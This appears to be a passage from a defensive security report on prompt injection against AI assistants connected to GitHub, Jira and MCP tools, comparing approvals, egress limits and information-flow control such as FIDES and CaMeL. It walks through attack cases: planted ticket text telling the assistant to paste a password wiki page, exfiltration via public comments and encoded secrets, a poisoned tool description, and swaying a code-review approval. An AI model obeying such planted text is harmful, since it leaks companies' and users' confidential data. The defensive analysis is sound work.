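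Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed far more often than tests with a fixed set of documents suggest. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks got past a combination of two defences every time, even though both defences train models to separate instructions from data. The attacks bypassed 12 other defences with similar ease. The paper also classes spotlighting as a method that makes attacks less likely to work but can't guarantee protection.

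Marking still takes little effort and probably helps against the crude attacks that made up much of Nakibly and Babo's census. But it has to cover every source. Manifold used pull request descriptions, which Microsoft's connector had left unmarked.

### Checking what leaves

GitHub's hosted connector scans what an assistant sends to public repositories. If a call seems to contain a password or key, the connector blocks it, explains why, and gives a link to proceed anyway. This would stop an assistant from pasting a working Amazon key into a public issue, whether by accident or because of an attack. In September 2025 GitHub (2025) promised the same protection for private repositories whose owners pay for its security features. A similarly named tool that GitHub (2026) released in May instead checks a developer's code for secrets before they commit it.

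This kind of scanner looks for text formatted like a secret. It won't detect a customer's name or the steps for opening someone else's invoice, and GitHub says that leaks of other information get through. An attacker can also have the assistant encode a secret first, as several attackers did to get past log masking.

Restricting where an assistant can send information works for any kind of information. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows does this. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment, and reaches the internet only through a firewall. Its calls to connectors pass through a trusted gateway, and its calls to the model go through a separate proxy. The owner must also list in advance every kind of change the agent may make on GitHub, such as commenting or opening a pull request. GitHub calls these changes "safe outputs", and anything not on the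 list fails, according to GitHub's *Example*.

This design blocks uploads to an attacker's server, but an attacker may still get data out through a permitted destination. *Under the hood* warns that an agent could hide secrets in issues, pull requests and comments. Four months later, Noma's researchers used GitLost to extract private data from the same product in a public comment. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes the same point about email, where an attacker can hide data in a plausible message if the agent is allowed to send it. An assistant that works in a tracker usually can't be blocked from writing to it.

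### Asking a person

Many products ask the user to confirm important actions. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, for example, Copilot Chat can read without asking but needs approval for other tool calls. Atlassian recommends clear prompts before any action that changes data.

Under that rule, Manifold's reviewer would have seen three requests: to approve the change, to start a pipeline in another team's project and to post a comment. The pipeline request should have looked strange, but a more careful attacker would leave out both it and the approval. The assistant would then read the payments wiki without asking, and the reviewer would see only a request to comment on a pull request they had just asked the assistant to review. They would catch the theft only if they read the whole comment before allowing it.

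People who see many approval requests stop reading them, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. They tested a web-browsing agent on simple jobs, such as posting a comment, on a simulated GitLab site. If the agent asked before every consequential click or keystroke, a job needed about three approvals on average, so someone who gave it 30 such jobs a day would have to approve about 90 requests.

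Having the user approve a source instead of each action can reduce the load. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can read and approve it once, and the agent can then carry out all ten. This gives the user more reason to read carefully, but a careless approval can cause harm through all ten tasks instead of one.

### Tracking where data came from

Filters and approvals try to catch bad text or bad actions one at a time. Another approach is to assume that a model will sometimes follow planted text, and to use ordinary software to track where every piece of data came from. The software can then refuse an action because of the data that influenced it, even if the action looks reasonable.

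*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. One model writes a plan using only the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, processes untrusted text. A program between them carries out the plan, records the origin of each value and checks every tool call against the company's rules. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) built a similar system, FIDES, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES lets the planning model read untrusted text but places tighter limits on it afterwards.

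FIDES attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label records whether it is trusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result gets the more cautious version of each:

combined data is trusted only if every source is trusted

readers of combined data = readers of source 1 ∩ readers of source 2

Suppose Ana, Ben and a customer can read a support ticket, and Ana, Ben and Chen can read a wiki page. Only Ana and Ben may read a summary of both.

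FIDES then applies two main rules before a tool call. An action that changes something important needs a trusted context, meaning that no untrusted text has influenced the decision to take it. A call that sends data out can go ahead if the context is trusted or if all the recipients are allowed to read the data.

### An outsider's ticket and a wiki page

At the invoicing company, a customer files ticket 512 and plants instructions in it telling the assistant to open the wiki page on production passwords and paste the page into a reply. A developer asks the assistant to summarise the ticket in a note for colleagues.

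1. The developer's request is trusted, so the planning model starts in a trusted context. It asks for ticket 512.
2. Jira returns the ticket. The software lets the planning model see the number and status but stores the customer's description out of sight, under the name "text A".
3. The planning model sends text A to a second model for a summary. The planted instructions may confuse the second model, but it has no tools. The software stores its answer as "text B", also untrusted.
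4. The planning model posts text B as a note without having read it. The rules allow this because the decision to post came from the developer's request.

Nothing in this sequence could trigger a wiki read, because the planning model never saw the customer's words.

The case is harder when a developer asks the assistant to do whatever the ticket requests. The planning model then has to open text A, which makes its context untrusted. If the planted text causes it to request the wiki page, the software checks the label and refuses.

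That refusal requires the company to list wiki reads among the actions that need a trusted context. The usual FIDES rules don't restrict reading, so the software would stop the theft one step later, when the assistant tried to send the page to the customer. It would block the message because the context is untrusted and the customer isn't allowed to read the page.

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway between the assistant and its connectors that does block the read. In a reconstruction of Invariant's attack on GitHub's connector, SAMOS stopped a session that had read a public issue from opening a private repository. This is the closest published test to the ticket example, but it is a single case. Somebody also has to label each tool by hand as handling confidential or public data, and a tool that reads both needs extra work. SAMOS would also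 block an honest developer, who would need a second session to fix a publicly reported bug in private code.

### What data tracking costs

Costa and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, and the number of successful attacks in separate runs, excluding cases the benchmark misjudged.

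| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with the rules enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES with the rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

On average across the four kinds of task, the ordinary agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Few companies would accept that drop for everyday work. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%, while *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. The loss evidently depends heavily on the model and the tasks.

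Some of this loss should shrink as models improve. GPT-4o often mixed up the names of the hidden texts, and o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Other losses come from the design itself. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right next step depended on the content of a message, so the agent had to read text that the rules didn't let it act on. Many engineering tasks have the same problem. For example, an assistant asked to "fix the bug as the reporter describes it" has to let the reporter influence the code.

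Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because the ordinary agent can act freely in it, when in practice a person would have to approve each important action. They therefore counted the tasks that agents could finish without asking anyone, this time with the model o3-mini.

| Agent | Tasks finished with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every important action | 24.3% |
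| The same agent, asking only when an action breaks a rule | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model the rules | 59.1% |

On this view, data tracking gives companies more automation for the same level of safety. Results from the simulated GitLab site support this. Text planted in its issues and posts diverted ordinary agents in 14.6% to 29.2% of tests, but never diverted Prudentia, which also needed no approvals. However, the tasks were ideal for Prudentia because an agent can post a comment without reading what anyone else wrote.

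### What data tracking misses

An attacker could still use the planted text in ticket 512 to make the summary false, for example by having it describe a serious flaw as a spelling mistake. The summary would then go to colleagues without breaking any rule.

Corrupted code reviews are a bigger gap. FIDES can allow a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text to influence an important action, on the grounds that one bit can't hold instructions. But for a reviewing agent, that bit may be the decision to approve the code, and an attacker needs to influence only that decision.

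The rule on sending data still allows some accidental leaks. If the context is trusted, the assistant may send data to people who aren't on the data's list of permitted readers, on the assumption that the user wants this. The assistant could therefore still put too much in a status report. Companies can require both a trusted context and permitted readers, but the assistant would then refuse more requests.

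The systems also depend on text being correctly labelled as trusted or untrusted. They treat the user's messages, standing instructions and tool descriptions as trusted, so they won't stop an attack that comes through any of these. An instruction file from a stranger's pull request would be just as dangerous as it would be without these systems if the software loaded it as the owner's guidance.

GitHub has put part of this idea into a product. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the product's author filter uses the same kind of labels, and that a similar method could later cover Jira. The system already labels data from private repositories but doesn't yet stop it from reaching public ones. Until it does, companies using Agentic Workflows have to limit which repositories the agent can read to prevent another GitLost.

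### Telling the agent from the person afterwards

When a control fails, the company needs to know what the assistant read and did. In Jira, whether it can find out can depend on the customer's plan. Defra's *Atlassian Rovo (Remote) MCP Server*, a note from the connector's trial period, reports that Guard Premium records which AI tool made each call and when. Without Guard Premium, an assistant's activity looked like any other use of Jira's programming interface and was difficult to tell from a person's. Atlassian may have changed this since. A customer can check by having an assistant read a test ticket and then looking for a record of that read in the logs.

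Whether the log names the tool would matter in a case like Cloudflare's. Suppose someone steals a developer's login and has an assistant read 2,000 tickets in ten minutes, on a day when the developer opened 40. An investigator could use the tool's name to separate the assistant's reads from the developer's, but without it would have all 2,040 in one list.

MCP leaves logging to whoever builds the connector, and according to the NSA many builders record very little. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a hash of the result. A hash, which is a short fingerprint of a text, can prove that someone has edited a ticket since the assistant read it, but it can't recover a planted sentence they removed.

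If a company logs the text itself so that it can explain a bad approval, it needs to restrict access to those logs more tightly than access to the tracker, and set a date for deleting the logs.

### Advice from the NSA and Microsoft, and Defra's rules

The NSA's sheet and Microsoft's June 2026 guidance both cover most of these controls. Defra takes a cautious approach. Besides limiting MCP to designated projects, it requires written approval from both the project's architect and the department's AI team.

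| Subject | NSA | Microsoft | Defra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of connector | Maintained projects, and a local copy for private data | Approved publishers, and a named owner for each outside connector | Only the vendors' own connectors in the trial |
| Access | Separate tools for each class of data | Only the tools an agent needs, and an identity for each agent | OAuth with few scopes, and only the projects needed |
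| Data going out | A proxy that allows listed addresses | Inspection of tool inputs for sensitive data | No sensitive data in prompts or context |
| Human approval | Warns that approvals may not cover later changes | For high-impact actions | For every tool call |

Microsoft adds the idea of "least agency", because an agent with few permissions can still do harm if it acts with too much freedom. Its example is a finance agent that uses an outside connector to check suppliers' bank details. The connector's developer changes a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn how to use the tool. The change adds an instruction to include a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices with each request. An analyst asks a routine question and gets a normal answer, while the summary goes to the attacker. The company has approved the connector, and each action is within the agent's permissions.

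Data tracking wouldn't necessarily help here, because it treats tool descriptions as trusted. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to those descriptions as carefully as changes to the agent's own instructions, and it also recommends several of its own security products. Neither Microsoft nor the NSA gives figures for how well the measures work.

Defra's approval rule is the strictest of the three and is probably practical only because the trial is small. A developer who must review every read as well as every change would face even more approval requests than the users in Kolluri and colleagues' tests.

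The clearest disagreement is over where the connector should run. The NSA prefers a local copy for private data, to reduce the chance of a leak. Defra's older note similarly advised running a community-built connector on British servers for the government's more sensitive material, because Atlassian's connector might route requests through the United States. Defra has since marked its older guidance as deprecated, and its current rules forbid community and self-built connectors. It now prefers connectors hosted by the vendors, for their consistent controls and built-in audit logs.

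Defra's newer position fits better with Atlassian's controls for Jira and Confluence. According to the older note, community connectors often log in with API tokens, and Atlassian's data policies cover neither those tokens nor third-party connectors. A department that hosted its own connector to keep records in Britain might therefore let the assistant read every page the department had classified as off limits.
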